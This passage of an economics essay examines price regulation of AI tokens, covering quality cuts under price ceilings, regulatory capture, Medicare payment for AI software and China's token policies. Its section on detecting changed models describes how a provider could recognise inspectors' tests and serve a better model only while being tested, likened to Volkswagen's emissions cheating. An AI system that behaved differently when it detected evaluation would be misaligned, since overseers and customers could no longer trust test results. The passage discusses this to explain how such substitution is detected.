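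This happened because the Board stopped airlines from cutting fares. AI companies under a price ceiling could still charge less, so a ceiling that was too high would probably lead to lower prices as well as better models. A legal minimum price, or a fixed price kept in place after costs had fallen far below it, would be closer to the airline case.

### How an AI company could meet a ceiling

In an earlier example, a company under a ceiling of 60 cents per million tokens lost 15 cents on each million when its chip costs rose to 75 cents. If it sent half of its requests to a smaller model that cost 25 cents to run, its average cost would fall to 50 cents and it would make a profit again. It could save a similar amount by letting the model reason for less time, storing the model's weights less precisely, or making customers wait so it could fill its chips more completely.

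A company could also change what counts as a token, since each developer decides how its models divide text. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it kept the previous model's price per token, but the new model split the same text into up to 35% more tokens. Anthropic said this improved how the model processed text. The change also raised the price for some customers, and a ceiling on the price per token would not have prevented that.

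Other documented changes in quality also come from companies that were free to set their own prices:

- On the day OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the software that chose which of its models answered each request failed. Sam Altman said this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".
- In August and September 2025, three technical faults made some of Claude's answers worse. At the worst point, Anthropic was sending 16% of requests for one model to the wrong servers. Its own tests missed the problem, and it took weeks to find the causes. It said it never lowers quality because of demand.
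- In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its coding product, to shorten delays. It reversed the change in April after users complained.

These cases show that answers can get worse while a product's name and price stay the same, and that even the company may be slow to notice. None of them shows a company secretly cutting quality to save money, but a company under a binding price ceiling would have a reason to cut quality and no incentive to announce it.

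Competition would limit quality cuts as long as customers could switch to a better AI model. It would do much less during a shortage, when every rival already had as many customers as it could serve. Mulligan and Tsui (2016) show in a theoretical model that a price ceiling can then start a "death spiral" in quality, even with many competing sellers.

A spiral can start if a worse product makes customers buy more of it. Suppose a strong model finishes a job with a million tokens that cost 50 cents to produce. A weak model's tokens cost only 20 cents per million, but it needs 3 million because the customer has to keep correcting it. Under the ceiling of 60 cents per million tokens, the company earns 10 cents on the job with the strong model and $1.20 with the weak one. The customer pays $1.80 instead of 60 cents. The weak model also uses a fifth more chip time, which worsens the shortage and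 leaves customers with even fewer alternatives.

A monopoly that sells several versions of a product tends to make the cheap one worse than it needs to be, so that richer customers will pay for the better one. *Regulation and Product Quality in a Multiproduct Firm* (1988) finds, again in theory, that a maximum price improves the version for customers who care least about quality and worsens the version for those who care most. An AI company might respond to a price ceiling by giving its ordinary users a better model and spending less on its most capable one.

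### Detecting a changed model

Testing a model costs an inspector far less than testing a water pipe. In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested whether answers from 31 commercial services running Meta's open-weight models followed the same statistical pattern as answers from the weights Meta had published. They sent each service the same prompts many times and found that 11 of the 31 did not match. The test doesn't show why a service differs, and some differences may have been harmless.

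This method needs a trusted copy for comparison, which outsiders don't have for closed models such as Claude or GPT. An inspector could instead compare a closed model's answers with its earlier ones. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou did this in 2023 and found that GPT-4 had become much worse at identifying prime numbers within three months. But critics noticed that every number in the original test was prime. The older version called nearly every number prime and the newer one called nearly every number not prime, so neither was really checking. The test showed that the model's behaviour had changed, but it was weak evidence about the model's ability.

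The number of test questions an inspector needs depends on how often the company substitutes a weaker model. Suppose the strong model answers 80% of the questions correctly and the weak one 60%. If the company always uses the weak model, an inspector who asks about 30 questions will catch it four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If it uses the weak model for one request in ten, the score falls only to 78%, and the inspector needs about 2,500 questions for the same reliability. At 10,000 tokens a question and 60 cents per million tokens, that test would cost only $15.

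The harder problem is that the company may recognise the test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution until it was over, and regulators exposed it only in 2015. An AI company could do the same if the inspector always used the same account or questions. Sending new questions through ordinary customers' accounts would make the test more difficult to recognise. In a 2025 study of model substitution, Will Cai and colleagues found that tests of answers alone miss subtle changes. They suggested running models on secure chips that can certify which program produced an answer, which would need the company's cooperation or a law.

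### Paying per token, per task or per result

The unit of sale also affects which shortcuts are profitable. Suppose a strong model uses a million tokens to attempt a task, costs 40 cents and succeeds 80% of the time. A weak model uses as many tokens, costs 10 cents and succeeds 10% of the time. The company could also have the strong model write twice as much as the task needs, which would double the cost without improving the result. The table shows the company's average profit per attempt under three kinds of price.

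| The company's choice | 60 cents per million tokens | 60 cents per task | 75 cents per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 20 cents | 20 cents | 20 cents |
| Strong model, twice the text | 40 cents | −20 cents | −20 cents |
| Weak model | 50 cents | 50 cents | −2.5 cents |

Only the price per success makes the strong model the most profitable choice. Some companies already sell AI this way. Intercom, which makes customer service software, charges 99 cents each time its AI agent resolves a customer's question.

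When sellers are paid by result, it is hard to decide what counts as a success. Intercom counts a question as resolved if the customer confirms it or leaves without asking for more help, and some of those who leave have probably given up. A seller paid by result also has a reason to refuse difficult work. If a legal dispute is ten times harder than a parking fine and both pay the same, the company will take the parking fines. To prevent this, a regulator would have to set a separate price for each kind of result. For much work, such as advice or research, nobody can tell for months whether the result was good.

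### Would a quality standard work?

The record from electricity and drinking water suggests that standards work when inspectors can measure the quality that matters and the penalty is large enough. For AI, the easiest qualities to measure are speed and reliability. A regulator could set a maximum average waiting time and a minimum share of requests that get an answer, much as electricity regulators limit power cuts. But a company could meet a speed standard by shortening the model's reasoning, so the regulator would have to test the answers too.

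A penalty has to exceed, on average, what the company saves by cheating. Suppose the company in the table sells a billion batches a month, each of a million tokens, and secretly uses the weak model for a tenth of them. It saves 30 cents on each of 100 million batches, or $30 million a month. If tests catch it four times out of five, the fine must be more than $37.5 million for each month of cheating. A regulator could afford to enforce this, since the tests cost almost nothing by comparison.

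Measuring the quality of answers across all of AI's uses would be much harder. Drinking water has to be safe for everyone in the same way, while one model may write software for a bank, translate Welsh and explain a diagnosis. A company's model could keep its score on a general test while its Welsh translations got worse. The regulator could test more kinds of work, but each new test would take time to design, and a new model might be on sale before the test for the old one was ready.

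A strict standard could also block improvements. If the law required a model's answers to stay the same, a developer could not correct a dangerous fault without breaking the law. If the law required only that scores not fall, the developer could make the correction, but a safer model that refused more requests might score lower. The regulator would then have to decide whether those refusals counted as a loss of quality.

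## Did regulated firms end up steering their regulators?

Rate cases, price caps and quality standards all depend on officials trying to serve the public. In 1971 George Stigler, who had earlier found that regulation did little to lower electricity prices, argued that officials often end up serving the industry they regulate. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, describe how his article became the standard source for the idea of "regulatory capture", although Stigler never used that phrase in it. He treated regulation as a product that politicians supply and industries try to buy.

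An industry has an advantage in influencing regulation because its members are few and each has a lot at stake. Suppose a regulator lets an AI company charge 3 cents more per million tokens than it needs. If the company sells 10 billion batches of a million tokens a year, it gains $300 million, while 100 million customers sharing the cost equally lose $3 each. The company can pay lawyers to attend every hearing, but few customers would read the filings to save $3.

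Stigler listed four things an industry may want from government: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, rules that hold back rival products, and legal control of prices. He thought firms usually prefer barriers over subsidies, because newcomers can claim a share of a subsidy.

Sam Peltzman extended the theory in 1976 by giving consumers some weight too. In an earlier example, a company makes a good for $2 a unit and earns the most by charging $6. A regulator who lowers the price to $5.50 costs the company only 25 cents of its $16 profit, while customers gain about $2.13. If the price is instead $2 and the company makes no profit, raising it to $2.50 gives the company $3.75 and costs customers about the same amount, spread thinly among them. A regulator who wants support from both sides will therefore choose a price between $2 and $6.

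Many buyers of AI are large businesses, which makes them better organised than the households in Stigler's theory. A bank that buys 100 million batches a year would lose $3 million from the extra 3 cents per batch, enough to justify hiring its own lawyers. But it might settle for a discount that households don't get.

### How influence works

In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to a book of studies on regulatory capture, Moss and Carpenter think outright bribery is the exception in the United States. They think it is more typical for an official to favour a company and later receive a campaign contribution or a job, without either side stating a deal. The movement of staff between agencies and companies is known as the revolving door. Companies also lobby officials to persuade them, which can give officials facts they need.

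A company can also influence a regulator without offering anything, because it holds the data the regulator needs to set the price. Moss and Carpenter describe a subtler form, cultural capture, in which officials come to share the industry's view of its problems and sincerely believe that helping it helps the public. Neither kind of influence is illegal, and a company may not intend either.

### Airlines and trucks

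The Civil Aeronautics Board is a standard example of regulatory capture. In 40 years it never approved a new trunk airline, meaning one that could fly the main routes between large cities, according to *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column in The Alpena News. The Board received 79 applications between 1950 and 1974.

The Board had no power over flights within a single state, and those in California and Texas were much cheaper than interstate flights of similar length. A Senate inquiry in 1975 found that Los Angeles to San Diego cost about $10, while Portland to Seattle, a flight only 20 miles longer, cost about $22. Southwest Airlines charged about $23 on weekdays and $14 in the evenings and at weekends to fly from Dallas to Houston, while Los Angeles to Las Vegas, almost the same distance, cost about $29.

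Traffic and weather explain some of these differences. States also regulated their own airlines, though more loosely. But established airlines valued their protection, and three of them sued to stop Southwest. It began flying in 1971, more than three years after Texas approved it.

Higher fares didn't make the airlines rich, because the airlines spent much of the extra money on more frequent flights. Stigler's theory fits the Board's policy on entry better than it fits the airlines' profits.

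Stigler tested his theory on the limits that states set in the 1930s on how much a truck could carry. He found looser limits where farmers relied more on trucks, and stricter limits where railways carried freight over short distances, on which trucks competed with them most. He concluded that farmers and railways had shaped the law. Carrigan and Coglianese describe a rival explanation, that sensible safety rules could have produced the same pattern. Where railway journeys are long, people tend to live far apart, so heavy trucks endanger fewer of them.

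The evidence on trucking rates is stronger. From 1935 the Interstate Commerce Commission decided which companies could haul most goods between states, and truckers set rates jointly through bureaus that Congress exempted from antitrust law in 1948. Farm products were free of these controls, and after courts ruled in the 1950s that this freedom extended to dressed poultry, the Department of Agriculture found that rates for hauling it fell by about a third. Costs for the same trucks on the same roads are unlikely to have fallen that far in a few years, so regulation had probably been keeping rates up. This evidence covers only a few products, but rates for full truckloads also fell by about a quarter after inflation between 1977 and 1982, as the Commission and then Congress loosened the rules.

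Truck drivers shared in the gains from high regulated freight rates. The economist Nancy Rose estimated in 1987 that union drivers earned about 50% more than non-union drivers under regulation and less than 30% more after deregulation. If AI companies employ few people, their shareholders would probably keep more of any gain from high regulated prices.

### The doctors who help set Medicare's fees

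Medicare, the American health insurance programme for the elderly, pays doctors according to a formula:

fee = (work + practice costs + liability insurance) × dollars per unit

Medicare officials can't easily judge how much work an operation takes, so they ask a committee of doctors convened by the American Medical Association. Specialty societies survey their members and propose how many work units each service should get. A proposal needs a two-thirds vote of the committee, and Medicare accepts its advice about 90% of the time.

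Chan and Dickstein studied 4,423 proposals from 1992 to 2013 in *Industry Input in Policymaking* (2018). They measured how similar the proposing specialties were to the committee's members by comparing the services each billed for. Hand surgeons and orthopaedic surgeons, for example, do much of the same work, so a rise in one group's fees tends to help the other. An increase of one standard deviation in this similarity raised the price by 10%, and the published version, *Industry Input in Policy Making* (2019), reports the same result. A service worth 2 units of work would rise to 2.2, adding about $7 to each bill at the 2014 rate of $35.83 a unit.

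Hard services might tend to come from specialties close to the committee. To account for this, Chan and Dickstein compared services that the committee reviewed at the same meeting and that a similar mix of specialties performed. Several specialties often perform the same service, and which of them join a proposal depends partly on how busy their staff are. The remaining differences in closeness were unrelated to features of the service that predict its price, such as the patients' characteristics.

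Medicare's total budget for doctors is roughly fixed, so this bias mostly moves money from some doctors to others. If every proposal had equally close ties to the committee, about $1.3 billion a year of Medicare spending would shift between specialties, or $8.9 billion if private insurers followed. Emergency doctors would gain 17%. Allocating the committee's seats in proportion to the number of doctors in each specialty, as critics have proposed, would shift only about a fifth as much.

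The committee may still be worth having, even though specialties close to it surveyed about a third fewer doctors and so supplied less verifiable evidence. When Medicare changed a price on the committee's advice, private insurers moved their own prices by about 0.9% for every 1%, compared with 0.3 to 0.4% for other Medicare price changes. Insurers have their own money at stake, so this suggests that the committee's prices contained real information. Insurers followed price changes proposed by close specialties only slightly more than those proposed by other specialties, so the evidence supports having the committee more than it supports the committee's bias toward close specialties.

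### Bribery in Ohio

In 2019 Ohio passed House Bill 6, which included a $1 billion bailout of two nuclear plants linked to FirstEnergy, an electricity company. The company had funded a $60 million scheme to secure political power for Larry Householder, the speaker of the state House, and to pass the bill. Householder is serving 20 years in prison.

FirstEnergy also paid $4.3 million to Sam Randazzo, a lawyer and lobbyist, shortly before the governor made him the state's top utility regulator. In a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, the company admitted that it had paid him in return for official help. Randazzo died by suicide while facing charges. Two former executives, Chuck Jones and Michael Dowling, went on trial over the payment. One dispute at the trial was whether Randazzo counted as a public official when he received the money. The case ended in a mistrial in March 2026 after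 jurors deliberated for nine days. ABC News' *Ex-FirstEnergy executives reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme* (2026) reports new charges in June.

The $1 billion was more than 16 times what the scheme cost, and it took a federal investigation to expose the scheme. Ohio later repealed the nuclear subsidy, but in July 2026 the state's Supreme Court upheld a decision on a coal plant fee that also stems from the scandal. Challengers say the decision let utilities overcharge customers by about $115 million, according to the Marietta Times' *Ohio Supreme Court upholds utility commission decision allowing coal plant bailout fee* (2026).

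### When regulated firms lost

Cases like Ohio's show that capture happens but not how often. Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, reviewed the research, with an emphasis on utilities, and called the evidence on the causes and consequences of capture "scarce". Moss and Carpenter think this is still broadly true, though less so than it was.

Regulated firms have also lost some of their most important fights. Congress ended most controls on airlines in 1978 and loosened those on trucking in 1980, although most large airlines and the truckers' association had opposed the changes. Telephone companies lost their Supreme Court challenge to the FCC's lease prices, and many electricity companies earned less than their cost of capital around 1980. Peltzman later argued that industries fight less for regulation once it no longer pays them much. That fits airlines, which had spent their extra revenue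 on flights, better than it fits truckers, who still had plenty to lose.

Some famous cases of capture may not have been capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters, and scholars long treated this as a favour to existing stations. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found that listeners and radio manufacturers had also opposed opening more frequencies, because the existing limits kept costs down and reception clear.

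Sitaraman argues that critics often mistake the purposes of utility law for capture. Some of those purposes are to help businesses, by building up an industry or by protecting the firms that depend on it. The 1903 ban on secret railway rebates, for example, protected farmers, but the railways also supported it because the rebates were costing them money.

A regulator can do more good than harm even when the company it regulates has some influence over it. Moss and Carpenter call capture weak if the regulation leaves the public better off than no regulation would, and strong if it doesn't. Suppose a price limit saves customers $500 million a year and costs $100 million to run. If the company's influence wastes $150 million of the savings, the public is still $250 million ahead, and the best response is to reduce the influence. If it wastes $450 million, the public loses $50 million and would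 do better without the limit. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, but their evidence is case studies, not a count of how often it happens.

### Telling capture from sound policy

A price that suits the regulated company is weak evidence of capture, because a fair price suits it too. Carpenter and Moss define capture as regulation that repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the industry's because the industry intends this and acts to bring it about. To show capture, a study therefore has to estimate what the price should have been and show that the industry caused the difference. Philip Wallach notes in a review of Carpenter and Moss's book that most claims of capture make no rigorous attempt to do this.

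The best studies look for something that changes a company's influence without changing its costs. Suppose an authority assigns panels of commissioners by lot to set AI companies' prices, and some panels happen to include a former employee of the company. If those panels allow an average price of 66 cents per million tokens and the others allow 60, differences in cost can't explain the gap.

The former employees might be biased, or they might know about costs that the others missed. Chan and Dickstein argue that knowledge alone shouldn't raise prices on average, because a fair panel that knew less would guess too high about as often as too low. A later audit could help settle the question. If it found that companies' costs were the same whichever panel they had drawn, that would suggest the extra 6 cents came from bias.

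### AI companies' election spending

Two networks of political groups spent most of the AI industry's money in the 2026 US elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the total at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress.

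More than a quarter of the money went into one contest, a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Most of the Republicans either side backed in close general election races also lost. In October OpenAI's Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

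The public was paying attention, contrary to Stigler's theory. *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) cites an October survey in which 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted stricter AI regulation. The industry was also divided, so its two sides' spending partly cancelled out.

But a lost election doesn't mean the money bought nothing. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested general election races. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats. A donor who backs a candidate certain to win probably hopes for a hearing later. The companies would care as much about decisions on chip depreciation or tokens per GPU-hour as about an election, and those decisions would attract far less public attention.

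### When companies ask for rules

VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked on the same day for strict limits on AI. VandeHei and Allen read this as a sign that the companies don't trust themselves or one another to control the technology. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) says the companies may want rules that block new competitors.

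Anthropic had already offered lawmakers a bill in October. It would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Merchant, in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, describes this as a company trying to write its own laws. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but would not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

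A company can sincerely want a safety rule that also hurts its rivals. Suppose the law requires $50 million of tests for every new model. A developer that sells 5 billion batches pays 1 cent a batch, while one that sells 50 million pays $1. The tests may be worth that price, but the large developer gains an advantage over the small one either way. Researchers would have to find out whether cheaper tests, or an exemption for less capable models, would have given the same protection.

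None of these requests concerned prices. In Peltzman's theory, an industry has most to gain from price regulation when competition has pushed its prices down. If AI companies are selling below cost, as Phillips argues, they might therefore welcome an authority that set minimum prices or licensed new sellers. Airlines and truckers were in that position in the 1930s, when they supported the laws that imposed controls on them.

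### Who knows what AI costs?

The invented company spends $6 billion a year on running costs, and reporting them 5% too high would be enough to produce the extra 3 cents per million tokens. This wouldn't require a bribe, and an honest engineer's cautious forecast could have the same effect.

A regulator would also depend on the company to learn what its models can do. The company would want a model to look strong when officials set its price and weak when they decided whether it needed safety tests. Officials can check a model's abilities more easily than a company's costs, because they can test the model themselves.

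Nolan McCarty, a political scientist whose work Moss and Carpenter describe, shows that in a complex industry even a regulator who wants only to serve the public may have to rely on the companies' information. The results can look like capture but still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. In that case, the remedy is to give the regulator more expertise. Splitting the work among several agencies can make bribery harder, but Moss and Carpenter warn that it may leave each agency with too few experts to question the companies.

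### Which remedies work?

Outsiders can challenge a company's figures when its books are open. In November 2026 the staff of Ohio's utility commission, which Randazzo had once led, recommended steep cuts to FirstEnergy's requests for higher rates. *FirstEnergy Ohio defends rate hikes ahead of public hearings* (Lutz, 2026) reports that they objected to more than $20 million of miscellaneous expenses that the company had not attributed, and to $394,000 for coffee service. An inflated price between an AI company and its cloud partner would be harder for auditors to find than expenses like these, unless the partner also opened its books.

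Someone also has to check the companies' accounts, and Ohio funds a Consumers' Counsel to represent households in rate cases and in court. In an earlier FirstEnergy case, the commission cut a $190 million request to $34 million. In *FirstEnergy Rate Increase 24-0468-EL-AIR*, the office credits its own advocacy for the cut but warns that new charges could cancel out the saving on some bills. Companies often ask for more than they expect to get, so the size of the cut doesn't measure the advocate's effect. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller compared states in a 2014 study and found that commissions allowed electricity companies lower returns where consumer advocates took part. States that fund an advocate may also have voters who insist on low prices, so the advocates may not account for the whole difference.

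An advocate for AI customers would need engineers who could independently estimate the cost of a token. Rival companies could help, since Anthropic's staff would probably notice an implausible claim about OpenAI's chips. The Medicare study supports this, because specialties facing a less friendly committee collected more evidence. But rivals would have no reason to object to a claim that raised the price for all of them.

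Courts can reject decisions that officials can't justify, as the D.C. Circuit did with the FCC's reasoning on telephone prices. But they act only after someone sues, and they usually defer to agencies on technical estimates.

Employment limits usually bar officials from working for a regulated company for a year or more after they leave. There is little direct evidence on whether these limits lower prices, and the evidence on the revolving door is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers who left the Securities and Exchange Commission for private firms had generally been tougher in their cases, perhaps to show off their skill, though lawyers in Washington were an exception.

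Employment limits would make hiring especially hard for an AI regulator. The people who can tell whether a token really costs 50 cents mostly work for the companies that sell it, and many would refuse a government job that kept them out of the industry for two years afterwards. The regulator could keep paying their salaries for those two years. If it employed 50 such experts and 10 left each year, each on a salary of $500,000, this would cost $10 million a year, a thirtieth of what the company gains from the extra 3 cents.

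## Where do public bodies already set prices for AI work?

Medicare bases its fees for doctors partly on advice from a committee of doctors, and it also sets prices for a few services that AI performs. One is an eye exam for people with diabetes. The disease can damage the retina before a patient notices anything, so these patients need regular checks, but many miss them. An assistant in an ordinary clinic can now photograph the patient's eyes, and software determines within minutes whether the patient should see a specialist, without a doctor having to look at the pictures.

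The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the first system of this kind, IDx-DR, in April 2018. In a trial of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, it caught 87% of those who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the rest. Clinics had no standard way to bill for it until January 2021, when the American Medical Association, which owns the billing codes that American doctors use, introduced code 92229 for the exam. Medicare let the regional contractors that process its claims set the price for the first year, then set a national price for 2022, almost four years after the authorisation.

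### A formula built for doctors

The eye exam involves no doctor's work, so nearly all of its price has to come from the practice costs in Medicare's fee formula. Medicare counts staff time, supplies and equipment directly but treats most software as overhead. It divides overhead among services partly by how much work doctors and staff do, so a service that replaces their time is allocated little of it.

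Officials worked around this by giving the eye exam the same practice costs as an existing service, the adjustment of a contact lens, which also has no doctor's work in its price. That came to about 1.3 units, or about $45 at the 2022 rate of $34.61 a unit. The trial results did not affect the payment, which would have been the same for software that caught 95% of cases.

A single price per exam also favors clinics that do more exams. Suppose a camera costs $15,000 and lasts five years, the software company charges $25 an exam, and staff time costs $5 an exam. At a price of $45, a clinic that does 200 exams a year breaks even. One that does 50 a year spends $90 on each and loses $45, while one that does 1,000 spends $33 and makes $12.

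The price may help explain where clinics use AI. In a 2023 study, Kevin Wu and colleagues searched 11 billion American insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023 for billing codes that cover AI. Only two uses had passed 10,000 claims: the eye exam and software that assesses coronary artery disease. AI was much more likely to be used in richer areas, in cities and near academic hospitals. Those places also have more specialists and more money to try new equipment, so the price is only one possible cause.

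The formula causes a different problem when AI helps a doctor instead of replacing one. Suppose reading a scan is worth 2 units of work, or $66.80 at the 2026 rate of $33.40 a unit for most doctors. AI then halves the time it takes, and Medicare eventually cuts its value to 1 unit. In the time that one scan used to take, a practice can now read two and collect the same $66.80. If the software costs $10 a scan, the practice is $20 worse off than before. Medicare's budget for doctors is roughly fixed, so most of the saving goes to doctors in other specialties.

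Since 2026 Medicare has made part of this cut automatically. It took 2.5% off the work units of most services that doctors don't bill by time, on the assumption that doctors get faster with practice and better tools, and it plans to repeat the adjustment every three years. This works much like the X factor in a price cap. The cut lowers the price of a doctor's reading but doesn't affect the autonomous eye exam, which has no work units to reduce.

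Medicare officials know that software fits their payment formula badly. When they proposed the 2026 rates in July 2025, they asked doctors, hospitals and companies how Medicare should pay for software and AI.

### Hospital software

Medicare pays hospitals by other methods, and these rely more on what the software company charges. HeartFlow sells software that turns a scan of the heart into a model of blood flow through the arteries. The company said its price was about $1,500, and in 2018 Medicare set the hospital payment at $1,450.50. By 2020, bills from hospitals that had used the software suggested an average cost of under $800, and Medicare cut the payment by about a third, to $950.50.

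The lower figure may be an underestimate. Medicare estimates a hospital's cost by multiplying the amount billed by the department's cost-to-charge ratio. If a hospital pays $1,000 for an analysis and bills $2,000, and its scanning department's ratio is 0.3, Medicare records a cost of $600. A department that marks up its own scans heavily and bought-in software lightly will therefore make the software look cheaper than it is. Officials seem to have allowed for this, since they set the payment well above the average they had calculated.

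Medicare normally pays hospitals a fixed amount per inpatient stay. It can add a temporary payment for a new technology, usually 65% of either the technology's cost or the hospital's costs above the fixed payment, whichever is lower. In the 2021 fiscal year, Viz.ai's stroke software, which looks for blocked vessels in brain scans and alerts a specialist, became the first AI software to qualify. The maximum payment was $1,040 per patient, which implies that the software cost $1,600 per patient. For a stay with a fixed payment of $20,000, the hospital would get an extra $650 if its costs were $21,000 and the full $1,040 if they were $25,000.

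A payment per patient is an awkward way to cover a subscription. If a hospital pays $25,000 a year for the software and uses it on 16 Medicare patients, the subscription costs about $1,560 per patient, and the extra payments don't cover it. With 100 patients, the cost falls to $250 each, but the hospital could collect up to $104,000. Medicare based its maximum payment on a guess about how many patients an average hospital would have.

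The extra payment lasts two or three years. After that, the hospital has to pay for the software out of the fixed amount for the stay, so it will keep the software only if the savings or better care are worth the cost. Medicare then prices only the treatment, and the hospital negotiates the price of the AI with the software company.

Medicare is also trying payment by result. In December 2025 it announced ACCESS, a ten-year experiment due to start in July 2026. ACCESS pays organisations to manage chronic conditions with the help of technology and withholds part of the money if patients' health doesn't improve enough.

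### China has named the unit

China has done more than any other large country to organise the sale of tokens. Its official statements do not indicate that it is about to fix their price, although much of the English-language coverage suggests this.

In March 2026, China's national committee that approves scientific terms released *ciyuan* for trial use as the Chinese word for "token", according to a notice cited in *The Token Economy Paradigm in the Intelligent Era* (Li and Wu, 2026). Liu Liehong, the head of the National Data Administration, called tokens "settlement units" that are "measurable, priceable, and tradable". Xinhua's *China rolls out "token factories" to drive AI economy* (2026) compares the token with the kilowatt-hour.

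The comparison makes tokens seem more uniform than they are, because the committee standardised the term but the quantity it describes still differs between models. *When Tokens Become a Yardstick of Value* (Cheng, 2026) gives the example of a short Chinese sentence about the weather, in which some models merge several characters into one token and others count each character separately. As with Claude Opus 4.7, the same price per token can therefore buy different amounts of text. An AI agent may also use several models at different prices, and its users can hardly tell how many tokens they have bought or from which model. In August 2026 Liu himself said that equal numbers of tokens can differ greatly in value, and that officials needed to study how to measure this.

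### What Beijing's plan regulates

The city of Beijing published the first provincial-level policy on tokens in September 2026, covering 2026 to 2028. It promises "token factories", which are data centres that sell finished tokens instead of renting out chips. The city will grade them on five main measures:

- the number of models they can run
- how many tokens they process per second
- the delay before the first token of an answer
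- how often they can reuse stored work
- how much electricity the building uses compared with the computers inside it.

All five measure speed, range or efficiency, so a factory could score well on every one while giving poor answers. The plan addresses answer quality separately, by supporting software companies and outside testers that want to build a platform for testing token quality. Chen Guangming, a city official, said that users who reach the same model through different sellers get answers of wildly different quality. The 2024 test of services running Meta's open models also suggests this. The plan also supports distribution platforms, where developers could reach many models through one connection and pay one bill.

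Chen said the government will not set token prices and the market will remain the main way of pricing tokens, according to Beijing Daily's *World-Class Token Factories to Take Shape Faster* (2026). He saw the government's job as providing quality tests, metering and distribution.

The grades could still affect prices indirectly. The city offers land, energy quotas and other support to leading factories, which lowers their costs. *The PRC's Token Economy Takes Shape* (2026), from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research centre, predicts that national standards will become benchmarks for government purchasing and for state-owned companies. A factory that failed to meet them could lose some of its largest customers without breaking any law. State-owned China Telecom has formed an industry alliance to build standards around itself, one way a regulated industry can end up shaping its own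 rules.

### The plan reported in November

24/7 Wall St.'s *China moves to standardize AI token pricing with "token factories" plan* (22 November 2026) reported that China would standardise how companies measure, price and bill tokens, and described this as a national price benchmark and, in effect, a price floor. Its only source was a post on X by Polymarket, a betting site.

The post probably refers to a speech that Liu had given two days earlier in Changsha. According to the summary in National Business Daily's *National Data Administration: Improve Standards for Token Metering, Billing and Quality Testing* (2026), Liu said that his agency would improve standards for metering and billing tokens and for testing their quality, and would prevent wasteful duplicate construction. The summary contains no price, price limit or method for calculating a price. A billing standard might require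 every seller to count tokens in the same way and list them on the invoice, but each seller could still charge whatever it liked.

Going by the official statements, the November plan covers units and bills, but that could change. The Jamestown Foundation wrote in June that early rules had dealt with who may trade tokens, and that oversight of pricing might come next. A Securities Times report on Guangdong province is headlined *Guangdong: Encourage Telecom Operators to Refine Token Pricing Standards*. "Pricing standards" may mean only a common way of charging, but if it came to mean common prices, the operators would be setting them together.

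### Trading platforms and telecom packages

Inner Mongolia, a northern region with plenty of renewable power, launched a token trading platform in May 2026. According to Xinhua, the platform matches buyers with sellers, lets buyers call the models and settles the payments. Guangdong opened its own platform in November, which also offers a trusted metering service, according to Zhang (2026), in *Guangdong Token Trading and Service Platform Launched*. Exchanges like these could eventually give regulators a public record of what buyers paid for comparable products, which regulators usually lack. The exchanges would need enough trades to be hard to manipulate, and a way to stop a weak model's tokens from being sold as a strong model's.

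Ordinary customers in China may see a price for AI tokens that a phone company has set. China Telecom launched trial token packages on 17 May and China Mobile followed on 20 May, according to China Daily's *China monetizes computing power via tokens* (2026), and China Unicom did the same. The packages resemble mobile data plans, with versions for households, developers and small businesses. The central government controls all three companies, so public bodies set these prices, but they do so as sellers competing with companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. The state could make tokens cheaper without passing a law by telling its companies to cut their prices, and the companies or the taxpayer would bear the loss.

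These packages arrived during a boom. Zhu's *China to Advance High-Quality Development of Token Economy, NDA Director Says* gives official figures of about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 and more than 140 trillion in March 2026. By June the figure had passed 500 trillion. Beijing's first token factory can produce up to 1.4 trillion a day, less than 0.3% of the June figure, so the policies are still small compared with the market they are meant to organise.

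Officials are also looking at units other than the token. In August Liu said they were studying payment by results and subscriptions tied to the value that tokens generate, according to China Daily's *China launches new data pilots, tests token subscriptions* (2026).

### What US agencies pay

A government that buys AI negotiates only for itself, so its price doesn't limit what anyone else pays. In August and September 2025, the General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for federal agencies, announced several deals at almost no charge. OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products for $1 per agency for a year. Google charged 47 cents per agency through 2026, and xAI charged 42 cents for 18 months.

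These prices are unrelated to cost. If an AI subscription normally costs $20 a month per person, an agency with 50,000 staff would ordinarily pay $12 million a year. A company that charges $1 instead presumably expects to earn back the difference through later contracts or the reputation that comes with government use. After a year, staff will have built the product into their work. A renewal at half the ordinary price would then look like a generous discount, even though the agency's annual bill would rise from $1 to $6 million.

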